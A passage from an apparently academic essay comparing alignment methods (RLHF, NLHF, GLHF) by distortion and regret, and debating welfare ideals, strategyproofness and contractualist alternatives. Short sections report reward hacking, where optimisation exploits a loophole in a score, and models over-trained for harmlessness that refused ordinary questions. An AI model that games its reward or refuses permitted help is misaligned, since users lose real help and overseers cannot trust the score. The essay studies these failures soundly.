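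0 ≤ (1.25 × NLHF's average utility) − (0.493 × the best average utility),

and the best average is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times what NLHF delivers. The same steps for other values of β give exactly the lower bound in the table, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee from this kind of data. The argument doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, provided that every pair appears sometimes. It does require that no utility is negative, since the inequality can fail otherwise.

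This optimality concerns what NLHF guarantees, and it doesn't imply that NLHF beats RLHF for a typical population. In a population where all contests are ties, every policy wins exactly half the time, so NLHF gives no reason to favour one over another.

### When RLHF does much worse

Without a limit on distance, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's bound. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses a population that we can describe with three responses, called Favourite, Plain and Niche. At β = 10, about 5 users in 10,000 value Niche at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everybody else values Favourite at 1, Plain at 0.1 and Niche at 0.

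Almost every comparison in the training data involves Favourite, which nearly always wins. Plain beats Favourite about 3.5 times in 10,000, while Niche beats it about 5 times in 10,000 because the few people who like Niche pick it reliably. Plain would beat Niche in 73 per cent of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any of those, so the fitted reward is higher for Niche than for Plain.

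This would be harmless if the model could give Favourite. But the pre-trained model almost never produces Favourite, and the distance limit prevents training from making it much more likely. The limit does allow a free choice between Plain and Niche. RLHF chooses Niche, which makes the average utility about 220 times lower than with Plain. At the same level of noise, NLHF guarantees a factor of no more than 5.

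The example needs extreme conditions. Favourite has to make up more than 99.9 per cent of the responses drawn for comparison, and in the proof, the pre-trained model produces it with probability below e^(−44,000). In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper that shares an author with the original, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study how this mismatch between the comparison data and the pre-trained model affects a version of RLHF that clips the rewards to a fixed range. They let B be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often each response appears in the data and how often the model produces it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, in what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B.

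In the example with Favourite, B is more than 40,000. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is about 7. Oko and colleagues find that if the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The exponential result is therefore mainly a warning about the choice of comparison data. Developers can probably avoid the worst distortion by collecting comparisons between responses sampled from the model they are about to train, but they might not avoid it if they reuse comparisons between another model's responses.

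Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, at any value of β, if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs are not independent draws. In theory, the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though Gölz and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

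### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A policy with a good average utility for the whole population can serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues, writing in October 2026, ask for the same guarantee within every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. They compare each group's average utility with that of the best fixed lottery for the group.

If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run NLHF separately on each. But a young woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups, and the system can follow only one policy when it answers her. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group quickly becomes impractical, because 20 groups have about a million possible combinations.

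Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It gives a user a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries, then uses her choice between two responses to update all of those groups at once. With enough data, every group's distortion falls to at most the bound in the table. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. A group with 1 per cent of users needs ten times as much data as one with 10 per cent.

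Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They used the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, and measured welfare on ratings not used in training. The figures below give the distortion in whichever group fared worst, averaged over many runs.

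| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| No training, each coffee equally likely | 1.12 |
| GLHF with a single group for everyone | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

In the worst-served group, the best fixed lottery would have given people about 8 per cent more utility than GLHF did, and 28 per cent more than NLHF did. Both methods that served everyone the same lottery raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. As the second row shows, the worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee picked at random. The gain from GLHF over no training is modest.

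These simulated users always picked the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theoretical bound is then infinite too, so the theory gave no reason to expect a good result. With β = 4, the figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue as each of sixteen personas. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Random answers did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

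GLHF can do better than any single lottery because it can treat groups differently. In the earlier example of two types of user with opposite favourites, a policy that is given each user's type has a distortion of 1/2. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on Gölz and colleagues' bound.

### Asking each person for more

The tie example relies on each user making only one comparison. Suppose each user instead compares a with two other responses, and her two choices are independent given her utilities. Then a wins both comparisons for about 25.6 per cent of users, because those who strongly prefer it nearly always pick it twice. If any other response is compared with two of its equals, it wins both for exactly 25 per cent. This difference identifies a, but detecting it reliably would take tens of thousands of users.

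Asking people to pick the best of three responses works in a similar way. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e^(βu), so response a wins about 33.9 per cent of its three-way contests. Each of the other responses wins a third of its contests that don't include a.

Halpern and colleagues review more general results. In some models where utility depends on a response's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the population's whole distribution of preferences. In another model, asking annotators to pick the best of three responses achieves essentially the same. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

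This information is even more valuable to a designer who cares about more than the average. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which everybody is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between people who love the first and people who love the second. A designer who maximizes the sum of utilities may not need to tell these populations apart, but one who uses maximin or the Nash product does. A designer who knows the distribution of preferences can apply any welfare function to it.

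Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with extra comparisons, their lower bound still holds for any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other by majority vote. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are both such methods. Changing a few utilities in the tie example makes response a lose every contest narrowly, though it still has by far the highest average utility. To use the extra comparisons to beat the bound, a method must therefore sometimes pick a response that majorities reject in favour of every alternative, because its supporters care much more. A developer might find that choice hard to defend to the majority.

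Richer questions also don't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison. All these calculations give everybody the same β, so they interpret consistent choices as strong preferences. A careful annotator and a careless one with equally strong preferences would get different utilities, and the careful one would have more influence on the result.

### Ratios and regret

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the earlier example, action A gave 90 people +3 each and the other ten −20 each, while action B gave all 100 people +0.5. If zero means that the system does nothing, the average is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. Meeting the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues would require rescaling the utilities so that the worst outcome, −20, becomes 0 and the best, +3, becomes 1. The table adds two harmful policies, which give everybody −1 and −2 respectively. Each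 ratio is A's average divided by the policy's average.

| Policy | Average if doing nothing is 0 | Ratio | Average on the 0 to 1 scale | Ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.891 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| Everyone loses 1 | −1 | −0.70 | 0.826 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| Everyone loses 2 | −2 | −0.35 | 0.783 | 1.15 | 2.7 |

If doing nothing is scored as 0, the ratio stops working when average welfare is negative. Both harmful policies have ratios below 1, which should mean they are better than the best policy. On the scale from 0 to 1, the ratios are in the right order, but a policy that hurts everyone gets 1.09, which looks like a small inefficiency and would have been close to the best result in the coffee study.

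The last column gives the regret, which is the best average minus the policy's own, in the original units. Moving the zero point changes both averages equally, so regret stays the same, and regret still makes sense when welfare is negative. It does depend on the unit, since doubling everybody's utilities doubles the regret but leaves the ratio unchanged.

The two measures can rank failures differently. In the tie example the ratio is 2.5, but the regret is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because almost nobody gets much from any response. Suppose instead that 42 per cent of users value only a, at 1, and the other 58 per cent value everything except a at 0.35. With β = 5, every contest is again a tie. Response a has an average utility of 0.42 and the others have 0.20, so the ratio falls to 2.0 while the regret rises fourteenfold to 0.21. Most people would consider the second case much worse.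 In the populations that push distortion up to its theoretical bound, the absolute loss approaches zero.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a direct bound on regret. For each group, they take the average utility that members would get if each received her own favourite, and subtract the average they would get from the best permitted lottery. Call the difference D. With enough data, GLHF's regret for that group is at most (c − 1) × D, where c is the bound on distortion. At β = 5, c − 1 is about 1.53. If members would average 0.90 with their own favourites and 0.85 with the best shared lottery, D is 0.05 and GLHF delivers at least 0.77. The distortion bound alone guarantees only 0.85/2.53, or about 0.34. The regret bound uses only differences between utilities, so it holds wherever zero is set on the utility scale, provided that no one's utilities span more than one unit.

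Both measures need a common scale. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) compare costs instead of utilities in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, and give an example with two voters who rank two candidates in opposite orders. If a rule uses only the rankings and one voter may care x times as much as the other, choosing the wrong voter's candidate makes the total cost x times as high as necessary, and x has no upper limit. Limiting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, but only by assuming that nobody's stake in a response is much larger than anyone else's could be. That assumption seems reasonable for responses about coffee, but much less so for medical advice.

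Both measures also compare averages, so they don't show who loses. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for alignment with a varied population, and ask whether their framework could be extended to measure fairness. One could, for example, compare a method with the best policy that leaves no one below a harm floor, as in the harm-bounded alignment that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. A system that always chose A would then have negative regret, because it would achieve a higher average than the benchmark by pushing ten people below the floor.

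## Whether an unreachable ideal is a useful benchmark or a goal

Distortion and regret compare a system with the best available policy, even if no one can build a system that follows that policy. For a whole society, probably no one can build such a system. Korinek and Balwit describe their ideal as "more a conceptual benchmark than a guideline for actual implementation". Whether this ideal is a good benchmark, and whether anyone should also aim for it, depends partly on why it is out of reach.

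### The cost of finding out what everyone wants

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi models alignment as a conversation. A group of N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they roughly agree about M different objectives. Their estimates of each objective must end up within ε of one another with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Nayebi's central result is that, in the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to

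M × N² × log(1/ε),

however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have.

In the proof, each agent has a private number and the objective depends on the total. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the chance that the two end up within ε of each other is at most 2ε × 2^t. With ε = 0.01 and a required probability of 95 per cent, t must be at least 6. Nayebi then multiplies the number of bits needed for one pair by the number of pairs, which gives the N².

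That last step seems mistaken, because one message can serve many pairs. Everybody could send a rounded number to a coordinator, who adds the numbers and sends back the total. For 8 billion people, this takes about 16 billion short messages, although there are about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Population size is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the formula implies.

The number of objectives, M, is a more serious problem, since the work required still grows in proportion to it. If what people want varies with the circumstances in ways that no general rule captures, every possible state of the world may need its own objective. A hundred yes-or-no facts give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people have to agree on a shorter list of objectives or rank them by priority. However, Nayebi's model requires the agents to end up agreeing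 with one another. A social welfare function can combine people's preferences even when they disagree, so the system only needs to know what each person wants.

Someone would still have to find the policy that serves all these people best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws here on an argument by Austrian economists against central planning. The planner would have to infer everyone's preferences from limited information, coordinate production across the world and plan for an uncertain future. Markets and other decentralised arrangements divide this work among many people, and can sometimes do it with exponentially less computation.

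This is a strong objection to putting one AI system in charge of an economy, but a weaker one to the definition of perfect alignment. The definition ranks policies, and leaving most decisions to markets is also a policy. If central planning works badly, it will get a low score. The argument does show that nobody could compare all the policies, so a developer who happened to find the best one could not know that it was the best.

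### People who misreport what they want

People have a reason to exaggerate when a system relies on their reports. Suppose a system must decide whether to allow building work at night on a street of 100 households. The work would be worth 1 to each of 99 households, while the last household, where somebody is seriously ill, would lose 1,000. The true total is 99 − 1,000 = −901, so a system that maximises the sum should forbid the work. But if each of the 99 claims a gain of 11, the reported total is 89 and the system allows the work.

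Wojtowicz and colleagues study strategyproof methods, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. One is random dictatorship: the system picks a person at random and does whatever that person likes best. A person's report matters only if she is picked, and then reporting truthfully gets her what she likes best. In the street example, however, random dictatorship allows the building work 99 times in 100, for an average total of about −892, compared with about −450 for a coin toss.

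The street illustrates a general result. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the welfare that the best policy would produce. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and almost everyone else slightly prefers the opposite.

They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. So in these datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. People choosing between kidney patients or food recipients differed much more in how strongly they felt than in which option they favoured.

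Other strategyproof methods exist in their model. For example, a system can put each decision to a separate vote, as long as extra support for an option never makes it less likely to win. This doesn't help the ill resident, because votes ignore how strong people's preferences are and a majority would allow the building work every time.

Ordinary RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. Suppose a system gives each response as often as the fitted reward model predicts that annotators would choose it, rather than always giving the response with the highest reward. If it faces the same mix of questions as in training, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if it answered each question by picking a random annotator and copying her choice. Annotators who reliably pick what they prefer then have nothing to gain by lying. As with random dictatorship, the drawback is that someone with a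 great deal at stake gets no more influence than anyone else.

A developer who wants to maximise a sum of utilities therefore needs to know how strongly people feel. But giving strong feelings more weight encourages people to exaggerate, and these remedies for exaggeration work by ignoring strength of feeling.

### Why developers might not try

Even a developer that could build an impartial maximiser might not want to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls the project politically infeasible because it conflicts with the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of succeeding. Developers with a public-spirited mission still have to raise capital and obey the laws of the countries where they are based. Korinek and Balwit similarly expect developers to focus on making a system do what they themselves want and to treat its effects on others as an afterthought. Developers may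 not have enough reason to find out what those effects are.

The leading developers' published work as of early 2025 fits this claim fairly well. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) recounts that Anthropic trained models to criticise and revise their own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The first list had 16 principles, which the researchers admitted they had chosen "in an ad hoc manner". Later lists drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about the company's own safety policies. Both companies concentrated on things a model should avoid, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and neither told its models to maximise the welfare of everyone they affect.

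These documents describe systems that serve more than just their owners. Anthropic also collected principles from the public, including one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Developers protect people who are not their customers, but they do so through specific rules.

Governments can also change what developers have reason to do. Korinek and Balwit favour taxes for activities that do some harm but not enough to justify a ban. As an illustration, let one system earn its developer 8 and another earn 3, and let each cost other people 5. A developer that ignores those costs will build both, for a total benefit to society of

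(8 − 5) + (3 − 5) = 1.

If the government taxes each system by 5, the developer builds only the first and the total rises to 3. A ban on both would reduce the total to 0. Under the tax, the developer makes the same choices as an impartial maximiser, although it cares only about profit.

Governments can also regulate the systems directly. Korinek and Balwit point out that bias in lending is easier to establish when an algorithm makes the decisions than it was when individual loan officers did. None of this is easy, because the tax has to match the harm and competing countries may not want to impose it. To identify the harms, Korinek and Balwit suggest compulsory impact assessments like those for new roads and pipelines. But the claim of political infeasibility holds only for the incentives developers have now, and a government that wanted to change those incentives would need some measure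 of welfare to set the size of the tax.

### Targets and benchmarks

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether describing a perfectly just society helps to improve a real one. Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, distinguishes two ways it might help. On the "Target View", the ideal describes the long-term objective that political action should bring about. On the "Benchmark View", we should use the principles that hold in the ideal to rank our current options. He argues that the ideal adds no useful information in either role.

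His argument depends on a distinction between an evaluative standard and an ideal. The standard specifies what matters and how much, for example that personal liberty and material well-being are equally important. The ideal is the situation that ranks best by that standard under favourable assumptions, such as that everybody obeys the rules. In the definition of perfect alignment, the welfare function W is the standard. Ideal social alignment is the ideal, in which society fully controls a system that does what W ranks highest.

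Wiens argues against the Target View, saying that we should aim for the best feasible situation. The ideal might be that situation, but we can establish this only by working out what the best feasible situation is, and then we no longer need the ideal. If the ideal is not feasible, we might aim for the feasible arrangement that most resembles it. That arrangement is the right objective only if it is also the best feasible one, so we have to identify the best feasible one anyway.

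He thinks the Benchmark View fails because principles that suit ideal circumstances may not suit ours. For example, a benefits office might use an AI system to decide claims, where each wrong decision costs 40 and an appeals process would correct every mistake at a cost of 1 per claim. In the ideal office the system makes no mistakes, so appeals waste money. If the real system gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, the office loses an average of 2 per claim without appeals and only 1 with them. Appeals save money whenever the error rate is above 2.5 per cent, so the ideal office's principle of having no appeals would be a bad one for the real office.

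Wiens still accepts that people may sometimes achieve more by aiming at an ideal they can't reach, though anyone who claims this has to compare the likely results with those of aiming at something else. He also thinks ideals may help clarify concepts. Korinek and Balwit use their ideal in a similar way, to help distinguish direct from social alignment.

A developer can also accept a welfare function as the right standard without using it to make decisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of users who say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers favours such a model. Yet the developer might do better by giving copyright holders a veto, because everybody might prefer that policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. The developer could justify the veto by its effects on welfare and then apply it without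 calculating anyone's utility.

### The problem of second best

The benefits office without appeals is more like the ideal office than the one with appeals, but it is worse. In Amartya Sen's well-known example of the same problem, somebody prefers red wine to white but would rather drink white than a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a version of this for markets in 1956. When a market can't satisfy every condition for efficiency, satisfying more of them doesn't always make it more efficient.

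Pattison finds the problem in older work on fairness in machine learning. In a just world, race would make no difference to who gets a job, but hiding race from a screening tool does not necessarily bring that world closer. Ted's tool, in Korinek and Balwit's story, discriminated anyway. Removing the data can even make matters worse, because developers need it to detect and correct unfair patterns. In Pattison's second example, a bail rule that requires equal outcomes for different groups may lead to more crime in the communities it is supposed to help.

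The problem is especially serious for anyone whose goal is ideal social alignment. A single system with enormous power and perfectly impartial goals might score very highly. If an equally powerful system had the goals of the company that built it, it would resemble the ideal much more than today's assortment of weaker systems does, but it could be far more dangerous than they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that an attempt to build the impartial system would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values".

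Any method that ranks systems by their resemblance to the ideal fails in these examples. Ranking by a welfare score doesn't, because a system's score doesn't depend on its similarity to the best one. If red wine is worth 10 to the drinker, white wine 6 and the mixture 2, she can rank the white above the mixture without comparing either to the red.

A defender of resemblance might reply that the drinker should compare wines by taste and ignore colour. That would avoid many mistakes of this kind, but to do it she has to know which features matter and how much, and then she can score each wine directly. Pattison and other critics call the ideal redundant for this reason.

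A welfare function can also accommodate Wiens's point that the right trade-offs depend on the circumstances. He suggests that a society with vast inequalities may be justified in restricting some freedoms that a more equal society should leave alone. The same welfare function can support a policy in one society and oppose it in the other. Suppose welfare is the sum of people's utilities, and each person's utility is the square root of her income. A policy takes 19 from one person and gives 9.5 to another, with the rest lost in administration. If the first person has 100 and the second has 1, the first loses 1 unit of utility and the second gains about 2.2, so welfare rises. If both start with 100, the first still loses 1 but the second gains only about 0.5, so welfare falls.

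### Improving systems without an ideal

Pattison argues that AI developers already manage without an ideal. Annotators say which of two responses is better without any picture of a perfect response. Testers known as red-teamers try to provoke a model into doing something terrible, and developers then train it not to. When a released model fails in some new way, developers patch it. Companies report progress by how well a model resists red-teamers' attacks, which measures its distance from the worst behaviour instead of the best. Pattison compares this to climbing out of a pit, where any of several routes will do, rather than searching for the highest mountain. The abstract of the version in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* calls alignment "rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory".

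This is good evidence that developers can improve a system without describing a perfect one, but much weaker evidence that they can do without a score, because RLHF trains the model to earn a higher reward. Some policy earns the highest expected reward, even if no one has described it. Pattison observes that trained models give inconsistent answers to moral questions, for instance when people ask in different languages, and takes this as a sign that they have not learned a general ideal. That may be right, but an inconsistent reward function can still have a maximum, and training moves the model towards it.

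The successes that Pattison cites also concern harms that almost everybody recognises, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Most people can easily agree that a model which assists murderers is badly aligned. When a population is divided on an issue, people disagree about which changes to a model would improve it.

Improvement by small steps may also stop at a local optimum. Two changes can each be good alone but bad together, and an early change can block a better one later. A hospital might have to choose between a system worth 5 a year for ten years and one worth 3 in the first year and 9 in each of the next nine, and be unable to switch later. If it compares only the first year, it chooses the first system and gets 50 in total instead of 84.

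Defenders of ideals see this as a reason to keep a long-term target in view. Pattison replies that AI will change society so much that any target described now would need constant revision. The hospital could also avoid its mistake more simply by scoring each system over all ten years. It would have to forecast what each system will do, but it wouldn't have to describe the ideal hospital.

### What the maximum adds to the score

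If a score already ranks the available options, knowing the highest possible score doesn't change the ranking. Regret is that maximum minus an option's score, so the option with the highest score always has the lowest regret.

The maximum possible score shows how much a system could still improve, which a developer can't tell from the system's current score alone. Suppose a system scores 60, and further work is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 5. If the maximum is 64, the work can't be justified, but if it is 200, the work may well be worthwhile.

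Whether an unreachable ideal is a useful benchmark or a goal depends on which policies count as available. In the earlier example of a limit on how far training may move a model, the starting model had an average utility of 0.26, the best permitted policy 0.5 and the best response 0.8. Better training can add at most 0.24 under that limit, and relaxing the limit can add up to another 0.30. A developer who knew only that the model was 0.54 below the ideal might spend years improving the training method when the limit accounted for more of the gap. An unreachable ideal is therefore most informative when it is reported with the highest utility possible under present limits.

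Korinek and Balwit's ideal cannot always be used to measure even a system's total shortfall. They require society to have a complete ranking of the options, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. A system ranked third out of ten might be almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. Measuring the gap requires cardinal utilities and a way of comparing them between people.

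### Optimising a score that is wrong

All of this assumes the score is right. Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad welfare function will do social harm even if the people who impose it mean well, and that goals that omit part of what people want can have disastrous side effects. The harm can grow as the system gets better at maximising the score.

Suppose a developer draws some policies at random from a very large pool and adopts whichever scores highest. Out of every 1,000 policies in the pool, 999 have a true welfare of 10 and score 10. The remaining one has a loophole, so it scores 50 although its true welfare is −1,000.

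| Policies compared | Average score of the chosen policy | Average true welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 13.8 | −86 |
| 1,000 | 35.3 | −629 |

As the developer compares more policies, the selected policy's score rises but its actual results get worse. The score is correct for 99.9 per cent of policies, but a search for the highest score selects the exceptions. Measures of shortfall don't reveal the problem either. If the developer calculated distortion from the faulty score, the policy with the loophole would get a perfect 1.

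Real training has produced a milder version of this. Pattison cites Anthropic's finding that models trained for too many rounds to avoid harm stopped answering people's questions. A refusal almost never contains anything harmful, so it scores well when only harmlessness is measured, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

Developers can't expect to find every loophole in advance. Nayebi argues that when a system faces a very large number of possible situations and its developers can check only some of them, reward hacking is inevitable somewhere. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It is inevitable because checks on a sample tend to miss rare situations, including those where mistakes do the most harm. If a situation arises once in a million interactions and a developer checks 100,000 interactions, the chance of missing it is about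 90 per cent. With 1,000 such situations, the developer would miss about 900.

RLHF limits how far a model can move from its starting policy. This limit keeps the model from reaching the best policy when the reward is accurate, but it can also keep the model away from policies that exploit the error when the reward is wrong in places nobody has checked. In the table, a developer who considers one policy does better than one who considers a thousand, so a faulty score can be tolerable for choosing between a few ordinary options but disastrous when maximised.

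Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations where safety is most at stake, since nobody can oversee every situation equally. The developer in the example could do something similar with little effort by examining the chosen policy before adopting it, because a score of 50 is conspicuous when nearly every other policy scores 10.

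## Arguments that aggregate preference is the wrong ideal

If a developer had an accurate welfare function and a system able to maximise it, the difficulty of learning what everyone wants, developers' incentives and loopholes would no longer matter. Some critics would still object, because they think either that the policy with the highest score could be the wrong one or that policies should not be chosen by such scores.

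### Values that share no scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, and that these values sometimes share no common scale. A woman might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. A utility function has to rank one above the other or assign them equal value, and either would misrepresent her view.

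Utility functions also leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or yielding to social pressure. Economists have tried to correct preferences for bias or addiction, but deciding what counts as a distortion requires a view about what is good for people. Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick" models of value, which record what people care about and why. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality rather than the longest possible life. They concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

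Defenders of aggregation can answer the first complaint by allowing a range of weights instead of requiring a single number, as in the earlier compromise for combining different people's utilities. Suppose the woman scores staying at 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving at 2 and 8. If she considers any weight on freedom between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable, staying scores between 4.4 and 5.6, and so does moving. Neither option scores higher at every weight, so they stay unranked. A third country that scores 7 on both counts beats the other two at every weight in that range. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself mentions partial comparisons between people, and Korinek and Balwit's partial social preferences, as possible solutions. This reply deals with gaps in people's rankings, but it doesn't supply the missing reasons. It also won't satisfy someone who denies that freedom can be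 given a numerical score.

### Norms that people could agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that, instead of aiming to satisfy aggregate preferences, each system should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should help someone make an informed decision about moving, without pretending to know which option is better for them, and should refuse to directly harm other people. Developers may already be doing something like this, because the annotators who supply data for RLHF often judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they would like for themselves.

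Under this proposal, the people affected by a system would negotiate its norms. The proposal is contractualist in a broader sense than Scanlon's, in that rules get their authority from an agreement that people reach, or would reach, under fair conditions. It has two main premises. The first is that people can agree on rules even though they will probably never accept one scale for ranking all consequences. The second is that a system that exercises power over people should follow standards that can be justified to each of them, and a high total of satisfied preferences does not justify a standard to the people who lose under it. If people fail to agree in practice, developers could use the norms that people would agree on under fair conditions. Where a system barely affects outsiders, each party could run its own.

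An appeal to hypothetical agreement has to specify what people would agree to, since everybody might prefer any of several rules to having none. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes as its ideal the agreement that the people affected would reach with unlimited time, information and reasoning ability. Because working this out is so demanding, a system would choose among simpler methods, such as simulating a negotiation or applying a rule that settled similar cases in the past. If a town bans noise after 10 p.m., the simpler method is to enforce the ban. But if all the neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and consent to the noise, a simulated negotiation would permit an exception.

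Levine and colleagues tried this with 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file that belonged to a collaborator it couldn't reach. In the easy half, breaking the rule brought a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the hard half, it benefited everyone involved, including the person the rule protected. Models that followed rules wrote short answers and did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose a method were usually right and wrote answers of intermediate length.

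The researchers judged which answers were correct by the contractualist ideal, so the experiment can't show that contractualism gives the right answers. It does show that models can apply the method at different levels of effort.

### When an agreement is also a welfare function

One way to make this ideal precise brings it back to the definition it was meant to replace. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by

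gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person n,

where each gain is relative to what the person would get without an agreement. This is the Nash product from earlier, with a particular choice of zero point. *Bounded Morality* (2026) instead formalises contractualism as the lowest total welfare of any individual, which is maximin.

In the earlier example, action A helps ninety people at the expense of ten, and action B gives everybody a small gain. If doing nothing is the alternative to an agreement, the ten would never accept A. Among lotteries that leave everyone better off, the product of everyone's gains is highest when the system chooses A about once in 500 decisions and B otherwise. Without the condition that everyone gains, A would have a far larger product than B, because ten negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Levine and colleagues state this condition in words,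 but their formula omits it.

Their formula also subtracts the cost of the method from the product, so its ranking of methods can depend on the unit used to measure each person's utility, unlike a ranking by the Nash product alone. Suppose a rule leads to a product of 4 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation leads to a product of 6 at a cost of 4. The rule scores higher, 3 to 2. Doubling one person's utilities doubles both products, and the negotiation then scores higher, 8 to 7.

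Contractualists don't have to use either function. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) compares people's reasons directly and asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a proposal. This keeps more of the original idea, because a reason can be weak even when the person who gives it has a lot at stake. A defender of aggregation can still ask what makes a rejection reasonable. If it is reasonable because accepting the proposal would burden the person more than rejecting it would burden anyone else, the comparison again depends on utilities.

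### Whether a total is good for anyone

In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2025) objects to adding up different people's good at all. She starts from the premise that everything good is good for someone, and argues that what is good for one person plus what is good for another need not be good for anyone. Suppose Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness, and moving some chocolate from him to her would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but Adam would be worse off, Bella would be better off, and there is no combined person for whom the change would be an improvement. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, apply this argument to measures of fairness in machine learning, which they think put too much emphasis on collective benefit.

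Korsgaard does allow comparisons between individuals' claims. She thinks a rescuer should save one person's life rather than give chocolate to thousands of others, because the person in danger has a greater claim than any one of them. If the choice is between saving one person and saving five others, each has the same amount at stake, and she denies that the larger number is itself a reason to save the five. The philosopher John Taurek, whom she discusses, would toss a coin. Instead of the highest total, she proposes aiming for the common good, meaning what is good for each member of a society taken separately. She takes as a model Rawls's principles of justice, which are meant to secure the freedom, opportunity and resources that any citizen needs.

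This ideal leaves many choices open. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard accepts that her view permits only Pareto-optimal changes in the name of the good, and that it can't rank two situations when the goods in them belong to different creatures. In the earlier clinic example, her view favors Mixed over Late because all three patients would be better off, but it doesn't rank Early against Mixed.

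A developer might try to fill the gap by comparing individual claims without adding them. Between any two options, the system would side with whoever has the most at stake. Suppose it faces these options:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ana has the most at stake between X and Y, a difference of 3, so X wins. Ben has the most at stake between Y and Z, so Y wins. Chloe has the most at stake between Z and X, so Z wins. Although everybody's utilities are on a common scale, the rule produces a cycle like the one under majority voting, which can't happen when the utilities are added up.

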